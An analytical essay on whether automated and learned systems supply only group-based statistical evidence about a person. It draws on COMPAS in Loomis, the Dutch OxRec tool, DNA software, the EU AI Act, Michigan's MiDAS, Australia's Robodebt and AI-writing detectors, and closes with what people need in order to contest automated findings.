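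Allen and Smiciklas also complain about "weird hypotheticals" that depend on knowing things nobody could know. Investigators could hardly establish that exactly 24 prisoners attacked the guard and learn nothing else. In a real case there would probably be blood, bruises and 25 men to question, and a jury would wonder why the prosecutor had brought none of this evidence. These examples also often include a "70 percent reliable" witness, but the meaning of that phrase is unclear. It might mean that three in ten of her statements are false, or that someone has tested her on identifying buses.

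This is a good reason not to treat the yard as a description of how courts work. But an unrealistic example can still help to separate a high probability from evidence about the individual, which usually go together. The example may also be more realistic outside the courts. A university that punished everyone on a course where nearly all the students had cheated would be relying only on a proportion, as in the yard, because nobody had looked for other evidence.

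### What holds on every account

Whichever theory is right, no one can tell the innocent man from the others using the count in the yard. Thomson, Enoch and colleagues, Smith and Moss give different explanations of why this matters, and on Chiao's graph the problem appears as a false positive rate of 100%. An institution can therefore ask, without choosing between the theories, how the evidence would have differed if this person hadn't done it. If it wouldn't have differed, the institution should look for evidence that would have. The theories disagree mainly about what to do when no such evidence can be found.

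The puzzle doesn't affect predictive decisions, so the prison can still search and question all 25 men.

Evidence about an individual can still be weak. A witness who is right six times out of ten provides individualised evidence, but nobody should convict on her word alone. Statistics have a further problem, because the percentage depends on which group is chosen. In *United States v. Shonubi*, a trial court used figures for other Nigerian couriers at the same airport to estimate how much heroin a man had smuggled. Chiao notes that the court could have considered many other groups, including smugglers who, like him, worked as toll collectors.

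Each part of an accusation also needs its own evidence. In the student's case, her drafts and file dates may be good evidence about who wrote the essay. But if the panel's only reason for believing she knew the rule is that 90% of the students on her course did, that part of its finding is based on evidence about other students.

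## Whether a learned system offers only statistical evidence

Developers train a learned system on past cases instead of programming it with explicit rules, so whatever it can do with a new case comes from what other people did, wrote or suffered. This suggests a sweeping objection. If the system can only compare the accused student with others, nothing it produces is evidence about her, and relying on it is like convicting a prisoner because of the count in the yard.

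The core of this objection is what Chiao calls the Powerful Intuition, that proving a claim about a large number of people who resemble you is quite different from proving it about you. The objection would apply to automated judges however fair, transparent and accurate they became. Chiao therefore considers it the best general case against them, but rejects it.

A political argument also supports the intuition in law. The state may punish Jones only if Jones broke the law, and courts exist partly to check this in each case. A court that relies on what is usually true of people like Jones has checked only that the state could rightly punish most of them. Chiao replies that courts must also treat like cases alike, which they can do only by comparing cases. When lawyers argue about precedent, they are arguing about which earlier cases the present one resembles. So comparing someone with others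 can't be wrong in itself.

### Two bail hearings

Chiao makes the same point about human judgement with two bail hearings. In one, a tool estimates risk from the arrested man's age, sex and alleged crime, and the judge follows it and detains him. In the other, the judge has no tool and detains him after considering his age, sex, manner in court, alleged crime, record, lack of steady work and drug problem.

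The second judge hasn't consulted any statistics, but her reasoning works only if people with drug problems and no steady job are more likely than others to flee or offend. Chiao thinks the most obvious difference is that researchers have tested the tool's generalisations, while the judge's depend on her own experience. Biased policing affects both hearings, because it influences who comes before the judge as well as who is in the data.

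The pair shows that people and machines both generalise. But the judge might also have learned that the man's sister had moved in and was driving him to work every morning, which a tool with three inputs could not have learned. So it makes more sense to ask what evidence the decision is based on than whether a person or a machine makes it.

### What the output depends on

A judgment learned from other people's cases can still rest on evidence about one person. A radiologist learned what a fracture looks like from thousands of other patients, but her reading of a new X-ray tells us about this patient's arm, because if the bone were whole, the picture would be different and so would her report. We can sort learned systems by asking whether each one's output would have changed if the fact had been different.

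| Type of system | Example | If the fact had been otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor using group traits | A reoffending score based on age, record and address | The inputs would usually be the same, and so would the score |
| Analyser of traces left by the act | DNA software, an essay detector | The trace would usually be different, and so would the output |
| Model that reads the person's own words and circumstances | A language model given a student's messages and drafts | It depends on what in the file influenced the answer |

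OxRec, which the Dutch probation service uses to estimate the risk of reoffending, bases its predictions on group traits. According to NL Times (2026), its inputs include age, gender, substance use, income and neighbourhood. Two men with identical inputs get the same score, even if only one of them will reoffend.

An error in the Dutch software showed how much such a score depends on the comparison group, even when nothing about the person changes. The system had been applying OxRec's formula for prisoners to suspects and its formula for suspects to prisoners. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), a statement by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), estimates that the swap led to a wrong assessment of risk in about a quarter of recommendations. One of OxRec's developers told NL Times that the original team had no part in the Dutch software.

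A man's criminal record reflects his earlier crimes, and it would be the same today whether or not he was going to commit another. In this respect it is like his postcode, although it seems more personal because he made it himself.

Speed cameras read traces. Chiao can imagine them becoming reliable enough to justify automatic tickets, which is plausible because the reading depends on how fast the particular car was going. An essay detector also reads a trace. If a student who used a model had written the essay herself, the text would probably have been different and the score lower. But a student whose own prose resembles a machine's would get a high score whether or not she used a model, so the score is weak evidence about her even if the detector is accurate for most other students. The university also relies on group evidence when it converts her score into a probability, because it needs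 to know what share of her classmates' essays machines wrote.

### The secret score in *Loomis*

The best-known legal challenge to a predictor of this kind came from Wisconsin. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received Loomis's scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending from a defendant's criminal file and an interview. They were high on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed sentences that included six years in prison.

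The company behind COMPAS treats its method as a trade secret. As the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) explains, Loomis could see his scores and check a list of 21 questions and answers, one of which recorded 12 arrests, but he couldn't see how the program weighed the answers. His expert witness testified that the sentencing court didn't know whether the program was comparing him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

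Loomis also claimed a right to an individualised sentence. The court agreed that COMPAS scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. It quoted a warning from the state's corrections department that a young, unemployed offender who was first arrested at an early age and has failed under supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence even if he has never been violent.

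The court nevertheless upheld the sentence, because the judge had given other reasons for it and said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. In future, judges could consider COMPAS scores, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. These limits are hard to reconcile with Loomis's own sentence, since the judge had cited the risk assessment as one reason for ruling out probation, but the court said he had given it little or no weight. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

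Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, doubt that adding other reasons is enough, because a judge who sees an apparently objective number may give too little weight to what she knows about the man. They argue that if it is unjust to convict someone on group evidence, it is also unjust to lengthen his sentence on it.

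They rely on Martin Smith's idea of normic support. Evidence gives a claim normic support if we would need a special explanation for the claim's turning out false. If a man with a high score stays out of trouble, we need no such explanation, because some high scorers always do. But suppose his mother, who knows him well, says that for years he has been taking harder drugs and getting into more trouble with the law. If he then suddenly stopped, we would want an explanation, such as that he had found religion or a steady relationship.

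The mother's evidence looks less special after the bail hearings. Her forecast also depends on what usually happens to people in such a decline, and some people give up drugs and no one can say why. Her real advantage is that she knows things the program was never given. Schmidt and colleagues accept that if anyone can make individualised predictions, software could in theory make them too. They deny only that COMPAS and similar systems do.

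A sentencing judge who asks about risk is also asking for a probability, so a high risk score can be correct even if Loomis never offends again. He has a stronger complaint about fairness than about evidence, since he may spend longer in prison because of what other people did.

### Who bears the cost of a prediction

*Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (Jorgensen 2021) develops this complaint. The right to be treated as an individual can't simply be a right to treatment tailored to one's details, because a tool with hundreds of variables might tailor its predictions more closely than any judge. Jorgensen understands the right as a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of the law. Keeping a high-risk group in prison for longer may make everyone else safer, but a member who would never have offended bears the burden of that policy, and other people's crimes don't weaken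 his claim against bearing it.

On this view, the authorities may use a factor to predict crime only if people can control it and know that it counts against them. If using it still imposes extra burdens that some people can't avoid, those people must get benefits that outweigh the burdens. The control requirement rules out age, gender and race. It usually rules out neighbourhood and education too, because many law-abiding people have no real chance of changing them.

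This objection applies even if the prediction is accurate. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that researchers warned the Dutch justice ministry in 2020 that OxRec's use of postcodes could lead indirectly to ethnic profiling. The ministry answered that there had been enough scientific evidence at the time to regard neighbourhood and income as relevant. That may be a good answer to someone who doubts the predictions, but a factor can predict crime very well even if a law-abiding person can't escape it.

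Publishing the factors might help criminals avoid them while they keep offending. Jorgensen replies that this matters only if a factor has little to do with the crime. Applicants to American law schools who practise for the entrance test become better at the reasoning it measures. Similarly, someone who avoids suspicion by not buying much ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can be made into explosives, has less to build a bomb with. Secret, complicated methods may not predict much better than simple ones. In a 2018 comparison that Jorgensen cites, a formula using seven facts about each defendant did about as well as COMPAS, which uses up to 137.

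Jorgensen concedes that a tool restricted to permissible factors may not predict street crime well enough to be worth using. Financial crime looks more promising, because it is easier to predict, each offence has more victims, and extra scrutiny is little more than a nuisance to most of the people it would affect. This is a better argument for auditing more bankers than for convicting them, because a wrongful conviction harms a banker as much as anyone else.

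### Refusing a benefit because of a prediction

A similar objection might apply to benefits. Suppose a county can't visit every child reported as mistreated, so it uses an algorithm to choose which ones to visit. Of the children whose records resemble Hannah's, three in ten are being mistreated. The algorithm classes her case as harmless, so nobody visits her.

The argument against this starts from the idea that a mistreated child should get a visit because she is being mistreated, not because she belongs to a group in which mistreatment is common. Whoever decides should therefore have evidence that justifies a belief about Hannah herself. Statistics about other children can't justify such a belief, so the county shouldn't decide on statistics alone.

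An example from the philosopher Lara Buchak supports the step about belief. Someone has stolen a phone from a room where only Jake and Barbara were present, and men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. Jake is much more likely to be the thief, but it would be wrong to blame him. Blaming him slightly less to allow for the doubt wouldn't help, because how much blame he deserves depends on what he did.

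Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, however, ask which legal system we would choose for our children to live under, one with philosophically better evidence or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They expect us to choose the second, and a county that wants to help mistreated children seems to have the same reason to choose the most accurate method. The reply is that a procedure's legitimacy doesn't depend only on its accuracy. An institution that refuses someone a benefit expresses a judgement about what that person merits, so it needs evidence that could support the judgement. On this view, a large gain in accuracy or efficiency can still outweigh the need for such evidence, provided the institution is open about the trade-off.

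This argument isn't needed to show that the county was wrong in Hannah's case. A visit is a response to a risk, so the decision is predictive, and a 30% chance of mistreatment is almost certainly high enough to justify one. The county's mistake was to choose the threshold that makes the most classifications correct, and so to treat missing a mistreated child as no worse than making an unnecessary visit. The argument is stronger when a refusal is also a finding of fact, as when a benefits office tells a man that he isn't disabled because people with his record seldom are.

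The argument also covers too much if it applies to every learned system. For example, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina learned from other people's eyes, and its score reflects how often similar images have come from people with the disease. But the disease damages the retina, so the photograph would very probably look different if the patient were healthy, and the software is using evidence about this particular patient, as the radiologist does.

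### DNA software

DNA analysis is the clearest legal example of software that reads traces. Schmidt and colleagues discuss Martell Chubbs, whom police arrested in 2012 for a 1977 murder. Only DNA connected him with the crime, and the sample from the scene contained DNA from two or three people. One laboratory calculated that one in 10,000 Black people would match it by chance. A program called TrueAllele, whose method is also a trade secret, calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidental match with an unrelated Black person. Chubbs eventually pleaded no contest, so no jury had to decide whether the DNA was enough to convict him.

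Schmidt and colleagues suppose that any of about 800,000 Black men in California might have been the killer. On that assumption, TrueAllele's figure gives a probability of more than 99.9999999999% that the DNA came from Chubbs. The laboratory's figure gives a probability of just over 1%, because we should expect about 80 other men to match. Either way the match is evidence about Chubbs, but its strength depends on a calculation that the defence couldn't inspect. Schmidt and colleagues set this problem aside and assume that TrueAllele was right.

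Schmidt and colleagues use Smith's theory to argue, against Smith, that such a match does give normic support. If Chubbs left the DNA, a single fact about him explains both the sample from 1977 and his profile in the database. If he didn't, another man must have had a matching profile, and the match between the two men is an enormous coincidence. They compare this with a woman who wins a hundred-ticket lottery every year for fifty years. She could be lucky, but we would reasonably conclude that somebody had rigged the draw.

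They don't think this reasoning works when the probability is only 95%, because a chance match would then be no great coincidence. But the two stories have the same structure at 95%, with one man in the first and two in the second. Only the probability has changed, which suggests that whether the reasoning works depends mostly on the probability. Schmidt and colleagues accept that the kind of support they describe may ultimately reduce to probability.

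The match also passes the simpler test of whether the output would have changed. Whether the match is strong enough to convict is a separate question, which does depend on the numbers.

### Models that read the person's own words

Language models are harder to classify. Chiao (2023) describes them as pattern-matchers. Prompted about the first person to walk on the moon, a model outputs "Neil Armstrong" because those words are the most likely to follow in its training data, not because it has the right causal connection to the event. One could object that the training data contain those words because Armstrong did walk on the moon. But the training data will contain hardly anything about whether the accused student knew the rule against AI drafts, so evidence about that has to come from her file.

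Suppose the file includes a message from her telling a friend that her tutor has banned AI drafts. She would hardly have written it without knowing about the ban, so a model that relies on it is using evidence about her. If the file contains no such message, the model may still conclude that she knew, because students on such courses usually do, and may explain that conclusion just as confidently. It would then have reached the same conclusion even if she had never heard of the rule.

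The same software can therefore provide individualised evidence in one case and group evidence in the next. It can also do both in one paragraph, inferring from a student's drafts that she used a model and from other students' habits that she meant to deceive. Its stated reasons won't reliably show which kind of evidence it used. The university can learn more by removing everything specific to the student from the file and running the case again many times. If the software still finds that she knew the rule, it would make the same finding about anyone on the course.

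Such a test checks only the connection between the file and the conclusion. It can't show whether she was saying what she knew, joking or repeating a rumour. A tutor who read the file would have the same difficulty.

A person's circumstances are even harder to classify as individual or statistical evidence than their words. The student was working nights and had three deadlines in one week, and those facts are about her alone. But they are evidence that she cheated only because students under pressure cheat more often. The judge used the same kind of reasoning at the second bail hearing. A long, detailed file can make a judgement look individualised even when much of it rests on generalisations like this one.

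### The line in European law

The EU's AI Act draws a similar line for predictions of crime. Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence, if they do so solely by profiling the person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The ban doesn't apply to a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a criminal activity, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. Under the Act's recitals, authorities should judge people on their actual behaviour.

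The word "solely" could have made the ban easy to avoid. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission's guidelines therefore require any additional element to be real, substantial and meaningful. A system that escapes the ban because it supports a human assessment still counts as high-risk and needs human oversight. The ban doesn't cover predictions about places rather than people, and it applies only to criminal offences, so a university's misconduct cases fall outside it. The ban took effect in February 2025, but about a year later the Future of Privacy Forum noted that no authority had announced any enforcement.

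The Act requires facts about the individual before the software is used but, unlike the philosophers' line, doesn't require the software's own contribution to be about the individual. A detective who already has a suspect's fingerprint could apparently add a risk score based partly on the suspect's age and income. The Wisconsin court reached a similar compromise when it allowed group scores alongside independent reasons. Both rules protect people when the only evidence against them is a profile, but they offer less protection when the other evidence is weak, because a score may then change the decision.

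Tools that predict reoffending are near the boundary. The Dutch inspectorate considers one of them, OxRec, an AI system under the Act, according to the legal article *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening*. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register says that a high score doesn't mean a person will certainly reoffend, and that probation officers give their own reasoned advice and explain how it compares with the score. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the exception for human assessments as covering reoffending too. But the verifiable facts about a convicted person mostly concern the crime he has already committed, not the possible future crime that the score is about.

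## Systems whose inferences were recorded as facts

In the 2010s, Michigan and Australia both used software to compare what people on benefits had declared with what employers said they had paid them. A mismatch is a good reason to ask the claimant about it, but Michigan treated it as a finding of fraud, and Australia treated it as a debt to the government. Both systems followed fixed rules that a clerk could have applied, and neither learned from past cases or produced a score. But courts and official inquiries have examined them in detail, so we can follow each step from the inference to the record.

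### Michigan: an unanswered questionnaire becomes fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. Under state law, an overpayment is fraud only if the claimant caused it by an intentional and material misrepresentation or omission. Every finding of fraud therefore required an interpretive judgement, which the software could not make. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes how the agency used MiDAS to determine fraud.

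The agency asked employers to report each worker's weekly pay. If an employer gave only a total for the quarter, MiDAS divided it equally among the 13 weeks. A man who worked for six weeks, lost his job and claimed benefits for the other seven would then seem to have been earning while he claimed. One claimant's notice listed wages of $733.45 for every week from early April to late June 2014, which her lawyers took as a sign that MiDAS had divided a quarterly total.

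When MiDAS found such a mismatch, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. The first question asked whether she had intentionally given false information to get benefits. The second asked why she believed she was entitled to them and offered eight answers, including "I needed the money". If she chose that one, or either of two answers saying that someone else had filed or reported for her, the software found intentional fraud, even if she had answered no to the first question. It also found intentional fraud if she didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. The US Department of Labor later reviewed some of these cases and reported that most came from unreturned questionnaires.

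MiDAS reviewed six years of claims, so many of the people it questioned had long since stopped claiming. The questionnaires went to online accounts they no longer opened or to addresses they had left. Emails telling people to check their accounts didn't mention fraud. A dishonest claimant might well ignore such an email, but an honest one who never saw it wouldn't reply either, so silence was very weak evidence of fraud. The answer "I needed the money" was no better, because an honest person without a job might naturally say it.

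The agency nevertheless told these claimants, "Your actions indicate you intentionally misled and/or concealed information to obtain benefits". It didn't explain why it thought so. It demanded the money back, a penalty of up to four times that amount, and interest of 1% a month. One woman had to repay $7,095 and pay a penalty of $28,380.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* calls MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" and recounts how the agency designed the process. A consulting firm had advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought it too harsh on claimants. The firm also recommended that an examiner review the software's proposed decisions and that the questionnaire make clear that a reply was required. The agency left that warning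 out. In some cases staff made the finding themselves, but they used the same decision trees as the software, so an unanswered questionnaire led to the same result.

To reverse a finding, a claimant had to appeal within 30 days. Many people first heard of the accusation after that deadline, when the state took their tax refunds. Even a prompt appeal might not help, as the facts in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) show. In December 2014, the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the hearings office sent his case back to the agency, which seized his tax refund the following June. The agency did not look at what he had submitted until September 2015, when it declared its findings void and returned his money.

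Some findings became harder to dispute because the claimant later agreed to them. One woman maintained that she had reported the wrong amount by mistake. But during her bankruptcy she signed a settlement in which she admitted fraud and promised to pay $6,793.70, so anyone who reads the record will see a confession.

A state spreadsheet lists 67,740 people whose fraud cases involved MiDAS. Officials first rechecked 22,427 of 53,633 flagged cases and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). This is the source of the widely reported 93% error rate. A second review covered 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed. Michigan Public (2017) reports that the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the software had made alone. WXYZ's *Michigan reverses 70 percent of fraud cases to refund 21m*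 puts all reversals at about 44,000, which implies the agency reversed more than 40% of the findings that staff had helped to make.

The 85% is best read as the share of findings that the agency couldn't support, because examiners in the second review overturned every finding that rested on a failure to reply, and they could do so without learning what the claimant had intended. Some claimants whose findings were reversed may have lied, but the agency had no adequate evidence of which ones.

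The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. In a February 2017 settlement, it agreed to review the earlier findings, and it refunded about $20.8 million. The state also dropped criminal charges against 186 people, and a new law forbids fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer identified. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in Bauserman's case that people could claim damages from the state for such violations of its constitution, and the state settled the case for $20 million.

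The federal court, however, refused to let claimants bring a group lawsuit against the system's designers and managers. Some claimants had received confusing notices and others none, so whether each had known of the accusation had to be decided separately. The agency had not examined each claimant's intentions individually.

### Australia: an average becomes a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, also relied on averaging. The overview of the Royal Commission's findings, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains the method. The Department of Human Services obtained each person's employer-reported income from the tax office and asked her to explain online any difference from what she had declared. If she didn't reply or didn't explain the difference, the department spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had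 given, which was often a whole year.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the financial year, a total of A$26,000. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other half and claims a benefit. Each time she claims, she truthfully declares that she has no income.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned each fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
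| What the system recorded | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

Her average for the year was A$1,000 a fortnight, but she didn't earn that amount in any fortnight, so the record is wrong all 26 times. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200 (an invented rule), the system will calculate that the government overpaid her by A$400 in each of the last 13 fortnights. She now has a debt of A$5,200, although she received exactly what she was entitled to.

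Like her, almost everyone who had income while the scheme was in force had earnings that varied at least somewhat, according to departmental data cited in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. Because earnings vary, the law set benefits by the fortnight, so that people would get help when they were short of money.

Even people who cooperated could end up with a debt. Some logged on and confirmed the employer's total, which was correct for the year. Nobody warned them that the department would then spread that total across fortnights in which they had earned nothing.

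The department could also add a 10% penalty. To justify it, officials needed good evidence that the person had broken the law by failing to report a change in her income. According to the Royal Commission, they seem never to have considered this. Later legal advice within the government was apparently based on the assumption that if averaging produced a debt, the person must have failed to report something. Officials who added the penalty were therefore accusing her of breaking the law because of an arithmetical assumption about her income.

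To reverse a debt, people had to show what they had earned in each fortnight, sometimes five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had since closed. The department left its compliance staff's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

Deanna Amato had worked full-time for half of the financial year and then become a student, much like the woman in the example. She later told the Royal Commission, in evidence quoted by Austaxpolicy, that it was "really obvious" how the mistake had happened. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019), the government wrote to an old address and demanded A$2,924.28 plus a penalty. That was more than the A$2,882.20 she had received in student benefits, because the calculation included a fortnight when she hadn't received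 any. She learned of the debt when the government took her whole tax refund of A$1,709.87. After she went to court, the department finally used its power to ask her employer for the details and concluded that she owed nothing.

Other people had already won appeals at a tribunal, where some members held that an average alone can't prove a debt. The department corrected those people's cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, which made this easier. In November 2019, the government conceded Amato's case and stopped raising debts based solely on averages.

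The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people under Robodebt and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The government promised to cancel the debts and refund the money, and agreed to pay another A$112 million. The judge saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known that the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission later found that officials had colluded to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and concluded that it had traumatised people "on the off-chance they might owe money". TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the commission linked at least three suicides to the scheme.

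The new evidence led to a second settlement. In June 2026, a judge approved a further A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That averages about A$3,800 each. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* says the payments are due before the end of 2026.

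### Universities: machine-like text becomes dishonesty

Disputes over AI-writing detectors are less well documented, because universities usually hold misconduct hearings in private. In one of the better-documented examples, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported in October 2025 that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university said these figures were substantially overstated, and that it had dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigating them.

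Some of the accused students had to hand over their notes and internet search histories to show that they had done their own work. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her. During that time she was applying for jobs with a transcript that showed "results withheld". The phrase was accurate, but an employer could easily take it as a sign that she had done something wrong. The university stopped using Turnitin's detector in March 2025.

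A student in New York sued Adelphi University after it upheld an accusation that AI had written his essay. The accusation was based on a Turnitin result. In early 2026, a judge found that the university's decision had no valid basis and ordered it to clear his record.

A school in Hingham, Massachusetts, had more to rely on than a Turnitin flag. After the software flagged a pupil's history project, the teacher checked the document's editing history and found that he had spent far less time on it than his classmates had on theirs. The project also cited books that didn't exist. The flag was a reason to look, and the teacher then found evidence about this pupil's work. In November 2024, a federal judge refused to order the school to change his grade.

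Turnitin warns against treating a high percentage as proof of misconduct, yet one section of the NeurIPS conference rejected papers on a detector's result alone. The best detectors now rarely flag human writing as AI-generated, so they are much more accurate than MiDAS was. But even a correct flag doesn't show whether a student misunderstood the rules or used a tool her teacher had allowed.

### The case for automatic findings

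Supporters of automatic checks can point out that some people cheat, and that more will if nobody checks. Some of the Australians who received Robodebt letters had been overpaid. A university that never tests whether students write their own essays is also unfair to honest students.

But a penalty deters dishonesty only if honest people can expect to avoid it. The woman who lost her job halfway through the year had declared her income correctly every fortnight and still got a debt. Robodebt gave people with irregular work little reason to report honestly, since an honest report couldn't protect them. An essay detector is a better deterrent because a student who writes her own essay will usually get a lower score. The university can deter much of the same cheating by following a flag with a conversation about the essay, provided students know they may have to explain their work.

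People misjudge too. In Michigan, the agency reversed more than 40% of the findings that its staff had helped to make, a terrible record, though better than the software's. A written finding also gives someone an accusation to dispute, which applicants lack when admissions staff marking essays without a detector suspect them but don't say so. These are good reasons to require evidence from human judges as well, but they don't make an unanswered questionnaire a sign of fraud.

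In Australia, too, the government expected to save money. It forecast savings of A$1.7 billion over five years from the package of measures that included Robodebt, but the scheme has cost it more than A$2.4 billion.

### The error the cases share

In all three cases, somebody had evidence for one claim but recorded a different one. This can happen even when the first claim is true. For example, the average was correct for the woman who earned A$26,000.

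| Case | What the evidence supported | What the institution recorded | Errors particular to the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Her reported income may not match her pay, and she hasn't replied | She deliberately misled the agency | Incomplete data, notices sent to old addresses |
| Robodebt | She earned A$1,000 a fortnight on average | She earned A$1,000 in this fortnight and owes money | No legal authority, concealed legal doubts |
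| Essay detectors | Much of this text resembles machine writing | She cheated | False flags, unclear rules on AI |

The errors in the last column harmed people, but an institution could correct them and still record inferences as facts. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that a fault in importing data often led MiDAS to accuse people without all the information it needed. With perfect data, MiDAS would have sent fewer questionnaires to people who had been paid correctly, but it would still have recorded both a forgetful claimant and a dishonest one as fraudulent if neither replied.

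In the Australian case, Parliament could have based future benefits on a person's income over the whole year, as it does with income tax. The average would then have been the right figure to use, and officials would not have been turning a claim about the year into a claim about each fortnight. However, people who lost their jobs halfway through a year would have received less help. A law that merely allowed officials to treat the average as each fortnight's income would have made the debts lawful, but the recorded fortnightly incomes could still have been false.

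It is easy to miss when an inference starts being treated as a fact, because each step looks like routine administration. The Australian Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded in 2017 that Robodebt's debts were accurate "based on the available information". That standard suits a prediction, which can be reasonable and still turn out wrong, but whether someone owes a debt depends on what she earned. The British Post Office similarly treated shortfalls reported by its Horizon accounting software as theft by the people who ran its branches.

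The original inferences were still useful for deciding whom to investigate. Before Robodebt, Australian officials used the same kind of mismatch to choose about 20,000 files a year for review by an officer, who would contact the person and, if necessary, the employer. The federal judge in Michigan likewise saw nothing inherently wrong with averaging someone's pay to investigate an overpayment. If Michigan had used its software only for that, it would still have investigated many of the wrong people because of the faulty data, but it would have asked them about their wages before taking their tax refunds.

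## What a person needs in order to contest an automated finding

A right to appeal is little use to someone who learns of the accusation after the deadline, as many of Michigan's benefit claimants did. That right is only one part of *contestability*, the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it changed. The person must also know that there is a decision and the exact claim made about them. They need the evidence and method behind the decision, a standard to argue against, enough time and help, and a reviewer who can change the result.

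In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) write that American proposals for regulating AI mostly relied on checks of whole systems, such as audits and impact assessments. They argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions as well, modelled on due process, the American constitutional requirement of fair procedure. Even if an audit showed that a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest students, it couldn't show whether a particular flagged student is one of them.

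### What goes wrong without each part

*Notice* fails most obviously when a letter goes to an old address, as Deanna Amato's did. People who lose an opportunity instead of money may never learn of the finding. If software ranks job applications and the employer reads only the top 50, the applicant in 51st place gets an ordinary rejection and won't ask anyone to check the ranking, because she doesn't know it exists.

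The *claim* has to be specific enough for a student to disprove if it is false. "You have committed academic misconduct" could refer to a paragraph, a whole essay or a failure to cite something. If the university alleges that she pasted text from a language model into her essay on 3 May, knowing that her tutor had forbidden it, she can look for the file from that day and her tutor's email setting out the rules.

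Without the *evidence and method*, a person can only protest that the result is wrong. Bellovin points out in *Contestability* that in the United States, the Constitution or a statute often requires that people be able to challenge a government decision. Teachers in Houston relied on the Constitution when they challenged EVAAS, a program that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. A private company ran the calculations and kept the details secret even from the school district, which could dismiss teachers for low scores.

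In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the teachers' expert couldn't reproduce the scores used to evaluate them from the information released by the company that produced the scores, and the district had never checked them itself. The judge found that a data-entry mistake or a fault in the code could lead to a teacher losing her job without any way to discover the error. He allowed the complaint about unfair procedure to go to trial without requiring proof that any particular score was wrong. He threw out a separate complaint that the scores were an irrational way to measure teaching. He saw no need to make the company reveal its secrets, since the district could stop using the scores for decisions about teachers' jobs. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

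Defendants in criminal cases have often been less successful. In Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017), a lawyer for the Legal Aid Society of New York City describes regularly seeing defendants refused information they could have used to cross-examine computer evidence, because the information was a trade secret. Eric Loomis was refused information for the same reason when he challenged his risk score.

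Even full disclosure doesn't help much without a *standard*. Suppose the university hands over the detector's code, but no rule settles whether correcting grammar with a language model counts as cheating. The student can prove exactly what she did and still not know whether that clears her. Kaminski and Urban compare existing systems partly by whether they give people substantive rights or only a procedure. One of their examples, the American Fair Credit Billing Act, lets customers dispute credit card charges and lists what counts as a billing error, including charges the customer didn't authorise and goods that never arrived. Another, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions but hardly defines what would make one wrong.

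The billing law also gives a customer 60 days to write to the card company, which must normally resolve the dispute within 90 days and can't try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime. American copyright law, which Kaminski and Urban also examine, puts the burden of waiting on the person contesting the claim. A website that wants protection from liability takes material down when a copyright owner complains, and whoever posted it then has to argue for its return. Michigan's claimants were in a similar position, since the state could take their money before anyone had heard them.

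A person contesting a finding can need help as much as time. Few of Houston's teachers could have paid for a statistical expert and a federal lawsuit on their own, but their union could. A first-year student accused of cheating may have nobody to tell her that her document's editing history is evidence, or to show her how to save it before it disappears.

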